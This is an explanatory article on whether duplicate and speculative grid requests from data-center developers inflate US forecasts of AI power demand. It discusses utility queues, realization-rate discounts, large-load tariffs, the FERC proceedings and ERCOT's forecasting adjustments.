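# Phantom data centers: do speculative grid requests inflate forecasts of AI power demand?

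## Why one data center can appear in several power forecasts

A phantom data center is one that a developer has asked a utility to power but will not build at the location or size requested. This can happen without anyone lying, because a developer who wants one data center may ask four utilities for power and build wherever it first gets a good answer. The other three requests are then for data centers that will never be built. Utilities use such requests to estimate how much electricity their customers will want in five or ten years, and they plan power plants and lines based on those estimates. Since 2024, regulators, consumer advocates and parts of the power industry have argued that phantom requests push the estimates too high, especially for artificial intelligence.

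According to *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, American utilities and grid operators expected peak demand to grow by 166 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, up from 24 gigawatts in 2022 forecasts for the same five years. The 166 gigawatts equal about a fifth of the current peak, and data centers account for roughly 90 of them.

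### Megawatts, utilities and queues

A watt measures how fast something draws electricity. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. When the California utility PG&E cut 400 megawatts from its list of data center projects, Muir's *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs* equated the cut with the demand of 250,000 homes. At that rate, a gigawatt is the demand of roughly 625,000 homes. Projects of a gigawatt or more account for about half of the data center power that developers plan to switch on in the next several years. Planners care most about peak demand, the highest draw in a period, because power plants and lines have to be big enough to meet it.

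A utility delivers electricity to customers in its territory. A grid operator runs the regional grid that connects many utilities and plans for its needs. ERCOT does this in most of Texas, and PJM does it in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states regulate most dealings between a utility and its customers.

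A large load is a customer big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold varies, and in Texas it is 75 megawatts. These customers apply to draw power from the grid by filing a load interconnection request. Power plants file a different application to supply power. A utility or grid operator's queue is the set of requests it has received but not yet connected or removed. The Texas queue held about 474 gigawatts in August 2026, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

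### From application to forecast

Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, boil the path of a request down to seven steps, though only a minority of utilities have all of them:

1. The developer and the utility talk about the site, the size and the timing.
2. The developer files an application, with a schedule for how its demand will grow, and pays a deposit.
3. The utility checks which lines are near and whether anything obvious stands in the way.
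4. The utility simulates what the new load would do to the wider grid and lists the upgrades it would require.
5. Engineers design the substation and the other equipment.
6. The two sides sign an interconnection agreement, which settles who pays for what and by when.
7. They build, test and connect.

Once the utility connects the site and lets it draw power, demand climbs slowly. Dominion Energy, which serves much of Virginia's data center industry, has found that cloud companies take three to five years to reach full demand, while data centers that rent space to many tenants take five to seven.

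A utility can add the project to its load forecast, its estimate of future demand, at almost any of these steps. Wilson and Meyer's team met with 17 utilities and other forecasting bodies, and every utility it interviewed counted contracted projects as very likely. But the utilities disagreed on which document makes a project "contracted". It might be the interconnection agreement, a letter in which the customer commits money and the utility starts design and construction, or the final agreement for electricity service, which some utilities prefer to sign only in the last year before the power goes on. Some forecasters also count projects well before any of these documents are signed. In its highest case, the California Energy Commission counts all projects with signed service agreements, half of those with active applications and a tenth of those with only inquiries.

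Utilities have a reason to count proposed data centers early. A data center takes two to three years to build, much less than a major transmission line, so a utility that ignored every project without a final service agreement would probably have too little equipment ready when new data centers needed several hundred megawatts.

In most regions, the forecasts used for wholesale markets and transmission plans start with the utilities, as the Electricity Customer Alliance's *Joint Customer Letter to FERC re Load Forecasting* (2025) points out. Many grid operators collect the utilities' figures, adjust them and add them up, and analysts add up the regions to get a national total. Suppose a developer requests 300 megawatts for a single project from one utility in Ohio, one in Virginia and one in Georgia. The project can then appear in three utility forecasts. PJM, the grid operator for the first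 two, can receive it twice, and a national total can include it three times.

Whether the total is too high depends on how heavily the utilities discount proposed projects. According to Wilson and Meyer, most forecasters apply a realization rate, here the share of proposed projects they expect to enter service, rather than try to work out whether a particular project will go elsewhere. If each of the three utilities counts the project at one third, the sum is 300 megawatts and the national total is right, even though all three local forecasts are wrong. If each counts it at two thirds, the total includes 300 megawatts that nobody will use. A queue full of duplicates therefore does not prove that the forecast is inflated by the same amount. The forecast's accuracy depends on the discount, and most utilities have too short a record with data centers to set one confidently.

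### Four reasons why requests exceed demand

People who complain about phantom data centers often treat several problems as one. One of these problems is duplicate requests, where several requests are made for the same intended project. The demand is real, and the error is counting it more than once.

A speculative request is one that a developer makes without a committed customer, a site or financing, so there may be no demand behind it. In Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, Tom Bailey, vice president of energy at the data center company Flexential, says that land brokers, private equity funds and shell companies secure a place in the queue and wait, betting that land with power will attract a buyer.

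Some requests are also for more power than the site will draw. A company that rents space to many tenants does not know what equipment they will bring, so it asks for the most they could need. Based on one utility's records, the California Energy Commission assumes that data centers will draw 67% of the capacity they request.

Some projects are real but late, so they appear in the forecast once, but in the wrong year. Grant County Public Utility District in Washington State has several hundred megawatts of new requests that may wait up to seven years, partly because permits for power lines are hard to get where so much of the land is federal.

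Only duplicate requests cause the same real demand to be counted more than once. They also need a different remedy, because a register that matched requests across utilities would expose duplicates but do nothing about a lone speculator or a project that is three years behind schedule. The distinction is less clear when three developers each request power for a site in the hope of leasing it to the same technology company. At most one of them will get the lease, even though each has filed only one request.

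### Why developers file more than one request

Karl Rábago, a consultant and former member of the Texas utility commission, told Utility Dive that a place in the queue costs less than the chance of using it is worth. As long as that is true, he said, "you'll buy queue positions all day long."

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to build one data center and has a 30% chance of getting power at each site it considers, independent of the other sites. Power at one site is worth $20 million to the developer, but power at a second site adds no value because there is only one project.

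The first request is worth 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. The second helps only if the first fails, which happens 70% of the time, so it adds $4.2 million. In general the nth request adds

0.3 × 0.7^(n−1) × $20 million.

The developer keeps filing until the next request would add less than it costs. At $100,000 a request, the twelfth is still worth filing (it adds about $119,000) and the thirteenth is not (about $83,000). If the project needs 300 megawatts, the result at three different prices looks like this:

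| Price of a request | Requests filed | Power requested | Chance of getting power somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 12 | 3,600 MW | about 99% |
| $2 million | 4 | 1,200 MW | about 76% |
| $5 million | 1 | 300 MW | 30% |

Every row describes the same intended project. Raising the price of a request from $100,000 to $2 million removes eight of the eleven surplus requests, but it also cuts the chance that the data center gets power at any site from about 99% to 76%. A price high enough to end duplicates leaves the developer with one request and a 30% chance of getting power, so higher fees shorten the queue partly by stopping real projects.

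Actual prices seem to fall within the range of the example. ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, takes a $1 million deposit from data center developers that want 50 megawatts or more, and other utilities have begun to include deposits and minimum payments in special tariffs for large loads. A refundable deposit deters developers less than a fee of the same size, because they lose only the use of the money until they get it back.

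Developers file some duplicate requests out of ordinary caution. Jason Carolan, Flexential's chief innovation officer, told the energy news outlet Latitude Media that his company often talks to several power providers at once to see which request will work out first. Thomas and Matevosyan add that developers struggle to learn how long a connection will take or what it will cost, so they file several applications for one facility as a hedge. If that is right, better information would reduce the number of duplicates without raising fees beyond what some developers can afford. Other duplicates have a less innocent motive. Muir reports that developers take the same project to several utilities in search of the cheapest power.

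### Why duplicates are hard to find

In an October 2025 letter to FERC, PJM's chief executive, Manu Asthana, explained why nobody compares utilities' lists of requests to find duplicates. *Pre-Technical Conference Remarks of Jason Connell* (Connell, 2025) includes the letter. PJM runs the queue for power plants in its region but has no queue for loads. Customers apply to utilities instead, and the utilities generally do not account for duplicates unless a customer files several times in one territory or with several utilities that share a parent company. In other cases, only the customer knows about the duplicates, and customers often refuse to disclose them for competitive reasons. Outside forecasters have the same problem because confidentiality agreements between data centers and utilities keep the details from them.

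Duplicate requests may also be hard to spot from the names on the applications. Utility Dive reports that developers buy land through vaguely named shell companies to avoid alerting competitors or local opponents. Two requests from one firm may therefore look unrelated. Zachary Ruzycki, who plans power supply for the Minnesota cooperative Great River Energy, told the publication that some of the requests in its area could be duplicates but that there was no good way to tell which. Privacy rules may also limit how much of an application a utility's own forecasting staff can see.

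Grid operators, utilities and lawmakers have several ways to identify duplicate requests. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, looks for identical blueprints filed at different locations and assigns each a lower likelihood. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper asks its customers whether they are considering other sites. A 2025 Texas law requires developers to disclose their other requests within the state. PJM proposed in 2025 that its utilities ask about duplicates inside and outside the region. A list of stakeholder comments that PJM (2026) posted in June still included a question about how PJM avoids counting one project twice across zones.

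### Who makes the argument

Complaints about speculative projects in power forecasts predate the term "phantom data centers". In July 2024, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, warned PJM's board that forecasts rested on many projects that were not firm, committed or even identified, and that other customers could end up paying for equipment nobody needed (OPC, 2024). The word "phantom" caught on the following winter. In a February 2025 op-ed, Freed and Clements used "phantom" load for both several requests behind one viable project and a single request for a half-baked one. Latitude Media picked up the word in March, and Utility Dive credits Latitude Media reporter Bianca Giacobone with "phantom data centers". Tim Hughes of the developer Stack Infrastructure suggested "vaporwatts", which has not caught on.

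Peter Freed ran energy strategy at Meta and now has a consultancy. Allison Clements is a former FERC commissioner and now also a consultant. They want standard queues and fees "in the millions rather than thousands" for big projects, but they call it sensible for a company to look at a handful of sites in parallel. Freed told Latitude Media that large technology companies waste time sorting good sites from junk and get offered the same project more than once, so those companies would gain from the proposal. Brian Fitzsimons, another of Latitude Media's main sources, runs a company that sells software for managing queues.

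In September 2025, FERC chairman Rosner asked the grid operators how they screen requests and avoid double-counting, noting that improving a forecast by a few percentage points can affect billions of dollars. A month later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright urged FERC to "deter speculative projects" in a proposal meant mainly to connect large loads faster. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that FERC declined to write a single national rule and in June 2026 told the grid operators to draft their own. The forecast affects PJM more directly because PJM buys capacity years ahead to meet it. Bailey puts the cost of PJM's auctions at $2.2 billion for 2024–25 and $16.4 billion for 2027–28, an increase he attributes mainly to data center forecasts.

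Power producers have also questioned the forecasts, even though they sell electricity. Constellation Energy called data center growth overstated in May 2025 while it was negotiating to supply data centers, according to RTO Insider's *As it Pursues Deals, Constellation Says Data Center Load Growth Overstated* (2025). Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said in May 2026 that he expected demand to grow 2% to 3% a year in PJM and at least 5% to 6% in Texas, below many official projections, and that the company had held this view for nearly two years. High forecasts raise the price that existing plants can charge, but they also encourage competitors to build new ones, so it is hard to tell whether these companies benefit more from high forecasts or low ones. Burke was also talking about how fast construction can go, so his figures offer little evidence about duplicate requests.

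Utilities have the clearest reason to believe the high numbers. Regulators generally let investor-owned utilities charge customers for the plants and lines they build, plus a return on the investment, so a bigger forecast can justify a bigger and more profitable building program. But if a state commission decides that a line was not justified, the utility may have to bear the cost itself. Duke Energy's finance chief, Brian Savoy, is among those who say the industry must prevent "double, triple and quadruple counting". Data center companies also favor better screening, but their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warns that forecasts can also be too low, leaving new data centers without enough power.

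PPL, a Pennsylvania utility that expects data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030, denies that speculative projects inflate its forecast. Its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, told analysts that the projects "are real" (Levy, 2025, *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*). The company says that contracts back every project in its forecast, often with commitments of tens of millions of dollars. Few developers would hold a spare site for long if it required a commitment that large.

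## How many requests come to nothing

### AEP Ohio's missing 17 gigawatts

The queue of data center requests at AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, shrank by more than half after requests became expensive to keep. It stood at about 30 gigawatts when the utility stopped signing new service agreements with data centers in 2023. The Ohio utility commission approved a special tariff for data centers in July 2025, and by September the queue was down to 36 sites and 13 gigawatts.

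Latitude Media (2025) reports that under the tariff, a data center above 25 megawatts pays each month for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. For example, a customer that signs for 200 megawatts and draws 100 pays for 170 megawatts. A customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, owes all of the construction costs.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies concluded that the tariff was "culling duplicative or speculative requests", according to Hering and Dlin (2025) of S&P Global. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, and a national slump cannot explain the drop, because S&P's data center analysts raised their forecast of American demand that same month. This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers, because the price of a request changed sharply in one place while demand for data centers kept growing.

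It is hard to say how much of the missing 17 gigawatts was phantom, because part of the drop may come from a change in what AEP Ohio counted. Latitude Media describes the 30 gigawatts as anticipated load and the 13 as formal study requests, while Utility Dive calls both numbers the utility's large load forecast. If the first number included developers who had only made inquiries, some of them may have dropped off the list without changing their plans.

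Some developers may also have requested less power for the same building. At California's assumed ratio of 67%, a developer with a 100-megawatt contract would use 67 megawatts but pay AEP Ohio for 85. If it cut the contract to 79 megawatts, it would pay only for what it uses. If every developer did this, requests would fall from 30 gigawatts to about 24 even if no project were withdrawn.

Other projects may have been real but too weakly financed to accept the terms, or may have moved. For AEP Ohio, a data center that goes to Indiana is equivalent to a phantom because it needs no substation in Ohio, but a national forecast should still include it. Utilities do not disclose individual entries and exits, as the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie notes in *US utility large-load pipelines*, so outsiders cannot divide the 17 gigawatts among these explanations. The 17 gigawatts is also a net figure,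 since new requests may have arrived while old ones left.

Ohio's manufacturers think the demand that remains is still inflated, Utility Dive reported in early 2026. They buy a lot of electricity and worry about paying for a grid that data centers never use. AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP, had told investors that it would add $16 billion to its five-year spending plan, partly to serve data centers. Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects in *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) to building the grid around "the most optimistic number on somebody's spreadsheet." The association cites a national estimate that most requests will fail. That estimate is weak evidence about AEP Ohio's 13 gigawatts, because those requests had already passed a screen that most requests in the country had not.

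AEP's spokesman, Scott Blake, said the company designs its tariffs so that large customers pay their fair share and existing customers do not bear the cost of upgrades. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about money if the minimum payments cover most of the cost, but it does not support the 13-gigawatt figure.

AEP reported 190 gigawatts in its raw queue across its 11 states in 2025, but only 24 gigawatts of customer commitments for 2030, including 18 from data centers. AEP bases its forecast on the commitments, so most of the 190 gigawatts could turn out to be phantom without making that forecast wrong.

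Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern United States, cut its data center queue by nearly 40% in July 2026, to about 11 gigawatts, Techstrong IT reported. Exelon did this to prioritize projects it thought were more likely to go ahead, so the reduction reflects the company's judgment, whereas AEP Ohio's drop at least partly reflects what developers did when the price changed.

### Estimates from elsewhere

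Brian Fitzsimons, whose company GridUnity sells queue software, told Latitude Media in March 2025 that one of its customers, among the largest utilities in the country, had nearly 30% of its 2024 applications cancelled. That figure is a share of applications, so a small site counts as much as a gigawatt campus. Applications filed in December 2024 were only about three months old at the time, so the share cancelled can only rise.

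The public database Interconnection.fyi shows a similar rate, 162 withdrawals among 521 requests, but the similarity means little. The data go back to 1996 and cover only grid operators and utilities that publish their requests, such as New York's grid operator and a utility district in Washington State. Many withdrawn and completed projects also no longer appear in the public records.

Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs the grid software company Camus Energy, puts the failure rate much higher. She told Utility Dive that, "conservatively", there are five to ten times more requests than data centers being built, which would mean that 80% to 90% of requests lead to nothing. But this is an informed impression rather than a count, and some of the requests are for data centers that developers will start later.

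Developers had proposed at least 11 data center campuses around Minneapolis and St. Paul since 2020, and by early 2025 only Meta had begun construction. Some of the other ten may have been too new to have started, so this small count has the same weakness. Atkinson's explanation for the surplus is more useful than her ratio. She says even Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, because they cannot be sure of getting power or permits at any one site.

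The most detailed calculation comes from Australia. In the first half of 2025, the country's market operator, AEMO, collected data center requests for 44 gigawatts from the companies that run the networks. All the world's data centers together drew an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) explains how the consultancy, AEMO and the network companies cut the list down:

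1. The network companies identified 14 gigawatts of requests that they thought unlikely to proceed, for example because planning approvals were missing.
2. AEMO applied its usual tests for large industrial projects, which look at the status of the project and its grid connection and at the supporting evidence.
3. The analysts removed duplicates. If a future tenant asked for offers of a 200-megawatt site and three developers each applied for power, they kept one application and dropped two.

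The filters removed 82% of the requested power, leaving 7.9 gigawatts. Oxford Economics then applied a demand forecast that it had prepared for AEMO, under which only about 6 of those gigawatts would be needed by 2058. It counted the other 1.9 as phantom too, even though those projects had passed every test. This produced its headline finding that six of every seven requested megawatts are phantom. A demand forecast that is too low would overstate that share.

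The order of the filters also hides the number of duplicates, because requests that failed either of the first two tests were never checked for duplication. Oxford Economics expects the 6 gigawatts to draw only 2.8 on average over the year, but networks have to be big enough for the peak. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, commissioned the study. It builds data centers and would presumably like fewer speculators ahead of it in the queue.

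Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2026 that US utilities and grid operators will eventually commit to about 298 of the 1,066 gigawatts that data center developers have requested, or about 28%. A commitment means a utility has agreed to supply the power, but the developer may still build late, build something smaller or give up. An earlier Wood Mackenzie release, *US utilities have committed to 116 GW of large load capacity growth*, reported only 17 gigawatts under construction. The firm later put commitments above 160 gigawatts, so they would have to nearly double to reach its estimate of 298.

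Sources explain the other 72% differently. Techstrong IT emphasizes duplicate requests, while CoStar News' *Power system development seen lagging far behind data center project demand* (2026) attributes the gap to slow permits and late equipment. If CoStar is right, much of the missing power is real demand that the grid will fail to serve.

Even 298 gigawatts is more than three times the roughly 90 gigawatts of data center growth that American utilities and grid operators had forecast for 2025 to 2030. Those forecasts could still be too low even if nearly three quarters of all requests failed, provided enough of the committed projects came online by 2030.

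### Why the estimates cannot be averaged

| Estimate | Unit | Where the count stops | Share that comes to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridUnity's customer | Applications | Cancellations by early 2025 | Nearly 30% |
| AEP Ohio | Gigawatts | Queue in September 2025 | About 57% |
| Wood Mackenzie | Gigawatts | A utility's eventual commitment | About 72% |
| Atkinson | Requests per data center | Construction | 80% to 90% |
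| Oxford Economics | Gigawatts | Modeled need up to 2058 | About 86% |

The last column averages about 66%, but that average has no clear meaning. If a utility has eight requests for 50 megawatts and two for 1,000 megawatts, and the developers of the two big projects withdraw, it loses 20% of its requests but 83% of the requested power. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the other.

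The measured completion rate depends as much on how long requests are tracked as on the unit used to count them. Power plant requests have a longer record. Of the generating capacity that applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 76% had withdrawn, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari 2026). By number of projects, 19% were running. These rates can't be assumed to hold for data centers, because when a power plant leaves the queue, its share of the upgrade costs can fall on the plants behind it, and some of those then leave as well. Load requests should still be measured the same way, by following everyone who applied in a given period until they connect or quit. Outsiders can't do this now because there are no standard disclosure rules for load requests.

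A withdrawal also does not prove that a request was a duplicate. The developer Tract dropped a 30-building project near Phoenix amid local opposition, and Microsoft abandoned up to 2 gigawatts of reservations in the first months of 2025. Both withdrawals could have happened even if neither company had requested power for the same project at another site.

The reason requests fail matters for forecasts because it determines how the failure rate responds when the rules change. For example, two regions could each see 75% of requests fail. In the first, every developer files four requests and builds one data center. In the second, every developer files one request, and three in four never find a tenant. Discounting both queues by 75% would give the right forecast. If both regions then limited each project to one request, the first queue would shrink by three quarters and everything left in it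 would get built, so applying the old discount would miss three quarters of the demand. The second queue would stay the same. Failure rates from before a tariff may therefore be a poor guide to the requests that remain after it.

### How deposits, minimum payments and exit fees filter requests

Many utilities now have terms like AEP Ohio's. On March 31, 2026, a national database listed 77 tariffs and service rules for large loads, from 60 utilities in 36 states. Of these, 51 were approved and 26 were pending, according to Lindemann and Haynes (2026) in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. State regulators approved 29 in 2025, twice as many as in the previous seven years. Martucci (2026) reported in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that measures against speculation were still spreading in September, though the way utilities earn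 their profits and public backlash against data centers complicated these efforts.

The terms apply at different stages, with deposits and application fees due when the developer files. SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 fee and requires a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the project needs a further technical study. FERC found that these deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may deter a landowner with no customer, but they seem small compared with the value of a connection. The developer in the earlier hypothetical would still file nine requests at $310,000 each.

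Exit fees and collateral apply after a developer signs. AEP Ohio, for example, charges for construction costs, and Evergy, in Kansas, asks for two years of minimum bills up front as collateral. Holding a spare site then ties up a lot of money, so few developers would sign for several sites and cancel all but one.

A minimum payment comes later still, once the contract for power takes effect, so a developer who applies in five states and signs in one never owes it in the other four. It directly affects customers who sign for more power than they will use. It also lowers the value of a place in the queue, because a speculator who hopes to sell a site has to find a buyer willing to accept the payments, and more than a dozen of the 2025 tariffs run for 15 years.

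The research firm Enverus estimated that terms like AEP Ohio's would add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100-megawatt data center and could cut new requests by half, according to Utility Dive. Enverus was projecting future requests, while AEP Ohio's 57% drop was in requests already in the queue, so neither figure confirms the other. Enverus analyst Adam Robinson also expects shorter queues to help utilities connect large customers faster. Faster connections could further reduce duplicate requests by removing some of the uncertainty that leads to them.

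The tariffs favor developers who can pay, though, and ability to pay is an imperfect sign that a project is real. Robinson says most of the largest technology companies will pay more to get power sooner. Atkinson says these companies propose several times more projects than they need. Large upfront payments can also push out smaller developers who finance a building themselves and sell it to a technology company when it is finished. A tariff could therefore remove some real projects while leaving some wealthy companies' duplicates in place. Louisa Eberle of the nonprofit Regulatory Assistance Project is among the experts who say it is too soon to know how well the tariffs work.

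### The federal proceeding

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal that covered loads above 20 megawatts and called for deterring speculative projects. Large customers would pay the full cost of grid upgrades, and those willing to cut their demand when the grid is short of power would have their requests studied within 60 days, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). Wright asked FERC to take final action by April 30, 2026.

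On June 18, FERC issued show-cause orders requiring each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. The findings were preliminary. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC wrote that PJM's tariff "fails to deter speculative or duplicative requests". It cited companies, consumer advocates and trade groups that had complained of delayed studies, costs shifted to other customers and distorted load forecasts. The order does not estimate how large the distortion is.

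FERC asked PJM to justify why it doesn't charge a non-refundable application fee, make requirements stricter at each stage of a study, or require disclosure of similar pending requests for the same customer. The law firm Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) also describes a searchable public database with the total load customers propose to add in the region.

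The disclosure rule targets duplicate requests, but it has two weak points. The duty to disclose would fall on whoever buys the transmission service, often a utility that does not know about its customer's other sites. The phrase "same customer" may also not cover three developers competing for one tenant, or one developer applying through several shell companies.

FERC was more lenient with SPP because in January it had accepted SPP's new study process, which includes deposits. The orders do not cover most of Texas, where FERC lacks this authority, or the parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional grid operator. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* notes that FERC left open the possibility of a national rule later. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate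 solutions if the grid operators failed to act.

Five of the six asked for more time, and FERC capped the delay at 90 days. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lack matching new generation. One reason was that the plan intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States also keep control of retail contracts, so they still mostly decide on minimum payments like Ohio's.

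The grid operators filed their main proposals with FERC on November 16, 2026. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study large loads and power plants in a single one-year review. PJM has had no queue for loads, so a common review could make it easier to notice when one project appears in two utilities' territories. But a year is several times longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had suggested for a study, and a developer who has to wait that long has more reason to apply elsewhere in the meantime.

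## How Texas and other grid operators discount the requests

To turn a queue into a forecast of peak demand, a forecaster has to allow for duplicates, for projects that fail or run late, and for data centers that draw less power than they contracted for. The calculation is

expected peak = requested power × share that is not duplicate × share built by the date × share of contracted power drawn at peak

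In an invented case, a utility has 100 gigawatts of requests. Two thirds are duplicates, half of the remaining projects open by the forecast year, and those draw 45% of their contracted power when the grid peaks. The utility should expect

100 GW × 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.45 = 7.5 GW

Because the three shares are multiplied together, modest errors in them compound. The result would be 13 gigawatts if all three were a fifth higher, and 3.8 gigawatts if they were a fifth lower.

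Forecasters can also easily apply the same discount twice. If the utility checks its old requests and finds that data centers now draw 7.5 megawatts at peak for every 100 requested, that 7.5% realization rate already reflects duplicates, failures and low draw. Multiplying by 0.45 again would wrongly cut the forecast to 3.4 gigawatts. Other realization rates measure only whether the utility connected the site. Those need a separate allowance for low draw, but not for duplicates, because a duplicate never gets connected.

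### Early rules of thumb

In September 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organization, surveyed 25 large utilities about data centers. Utility Dive reports that about 30% of them counted proposed data centers at full size but assumed that demand would climb gradually. Another 30% or so discounted projects that looked immature, judging maturity by signs such as land purchases, permits and signed agreements.

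Ten of the utilities had requests equal to at least half of their current peak demand, but none of those utilities expected data centers to exceed 35% of peak within five years. If both shares are of the same peak, the utilities were discounting requests by at least 30%. Texas soon adopted a much steeper discount.

### The first Texas discount

Texas had to discount requests steeply because state policy let so many early projects into the forecast. A 2023 law required regulators to consider demand from customers who had not yet signed an interconnection agreement. Under the rules that followed, ERCOT had to include a project in the forecast if an officer of the local utility vouched for it in a letter.

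Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, showed ERCOT's board the result. The data center demand that utilities reported for 2030 had risen from 30 to 78 gigawatts in a year, partly because 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey instead of seven. Taken at face value, the utilities' figures implied a total Texas peak of 208 gigawatts in 2030. ERCOT made three adjustments:

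1. It moved the start date of every new large load back by 180 days. Recent projects had run about 220 days late on average.
2. It counted data centers at 49.8% of the power they requested, because sites due to open between 2022 and 2024 had peaked at that share.
3. It counted projects backed only by an officer's letter at 55.4%, the share of such load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025.

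ERCOT therefore counted a 100-megawatt data center backed only by an officer's letter as 27.6 megawatts in its forecast. ERCOT's *SAWG presentation to WMS* (2025) similarly reports that only 26% of the load in officers' letters had materialized, though this figure may come from the same records. The adjustments lowered the forecast 2030 peak to about 139 gigawatts, according to ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025). In June 2025 the state's utility commission let ERCOT use the lower forecast to plan transmission, according to Haesler's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025).

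This discount may be somewhat too large. A project due in December 2024 that opened three months late counted as a failure in the 55.4%, even though ERCOT had already moved the start dates to allow for delays. Data centers that opened in 2024 were also still adding equipment, so their power draw may rise. On the other hand, ERCOT applied the same discount to projects due in 2030 as to those due in 2024, although the later projects have more time to fall through.

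ERCOT discounted the requests more heavily in its own budget, which depends on a fee on electricity use. It assumed a delay of a full year and counted officer-letter projects at 20% instead of 55.4%. The discount a forecaster chooses depends partly on which error would do more harm. Overestimating demand in the budget would leave ERCOT short of money, while underestimating it in a transmission plan could leave Texas with too few power lines.

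### Senate Bill 6 and the 368-gigawatt forecast

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, is meant to make the requests themselves more reliable. According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, the utility AEP Texas applies the law by requiring developers to pay for a study, fund construction upfront, disclose overlapping requests, and show that they control the site and have the money. AEP Texas still reported 41 gigawatts of contracted additions through 2030 that met these criteria, nearly half the Texas grid's record peak demand.

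Karl Rábago, the former Texas commissioner, said before the bill passed that it was not specific enough to have much impact. The disclosure rule depends heavily on developers' honesty. ERCOT later listed documents, such as contracts and purchase orders, that could prove a developer's other statements, but it listed none that would prove a disclosure about similar requests.

The law did not immediately bring the forecast down. In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 megawatts by 2032, more than four times the record peak at the time. Data centers other than cryptocurrency mines accounted for 228,420 megawatts of the utilities' submissions for 2032 (Vegas 2026, *CEO Update*). ERCOT itself thought the forecast was too high. According to Texas Scorecard, ERCOT told the commission it had "concerns" about using the numbers to plan transmission or judge whether Texas would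 have enough power plants.

The following summer offered an early test. ERCOT (2026) recorded a preliminary peak of 91,134 megawatts on July 22, a new record and 9,400 megawatts above the peak of July 2025. Forecasts for summer 2026 compare with it as follows:

| Forecast for summer 2026 | Peak | Difference from 91.1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' figures, April 2025 | 109 GW | 20% too high |
| ERCOT's discounted forecast, April 2025 | 94.7 GW | 4% too high |
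| Utilities' figures, April 2026 | 112.4 GW | 23% too high |
| April 2026 forecast without newly reported large and medium loads | 98.1 GW | 8% too high |

ERCOT made both forecasts more than a year ahead, and the discounted one was much more accurate than the raw one. Weather alone can change the Texas peak by about 8%, so the discounted forecast's 4% error could be luck, but weather is unlikely to explain an error of 20%. But most of the demand for 2026 already existed when ERCOT made these forecasts, so a good result for 2026 is weak evidence that the same discount will work for 2030.

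Phantom data centers cannot explain the whole error either, because the April 2026 forecast was 7 gigawatts too high even without the newly reported loads. ERCOT had calculated that the peak would reach about 98 gigawatts if sites already in operation expanded on schedule, but only 90.5 if they expanded more slowly, and the slower case was closer to the actual peak.

Raw forecasts had also made Texas look short of power. An ERCOT report that counted officer-letter projects without the later discount projected a 6.2% shortfall for summer 2026 in the hour when demand is highest relative to wind and solar output. Texas broke its demand record several times in July with "no emergencies, not even close", wrote Doug Lewin, who leads Google's energy market development in Texas, in a post quoted by Utility Dive. New solar plants and batteries helped Texas avoid emergencies, as did demand that was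 lower than forecast.

### Batch Zero

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to correct the April forecast. The first was to discount later projects by a new realization rate, based on how many of the data centers and cryptocurrency mines reported in 2025 and due by March 2026 had started. The second was to use the results of Batch Zero, a joint study of large loads that also sorts them by readiness.

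ERCOT preferred Batch Zero because it would lead to an actual transmission plan and because the industry had scrutinized its criteria more closely. The commission agreed on June 18. According to ERCOT (2026), the sorting produces three groups:

- Base load consists of mature projects with completed studies, which keep the full amount of power already allocated to them.
- Studied load consists of projects that ERCOT still has to study to determine how much power the grid can give them.
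- Excluded load has to wait for a later batch.

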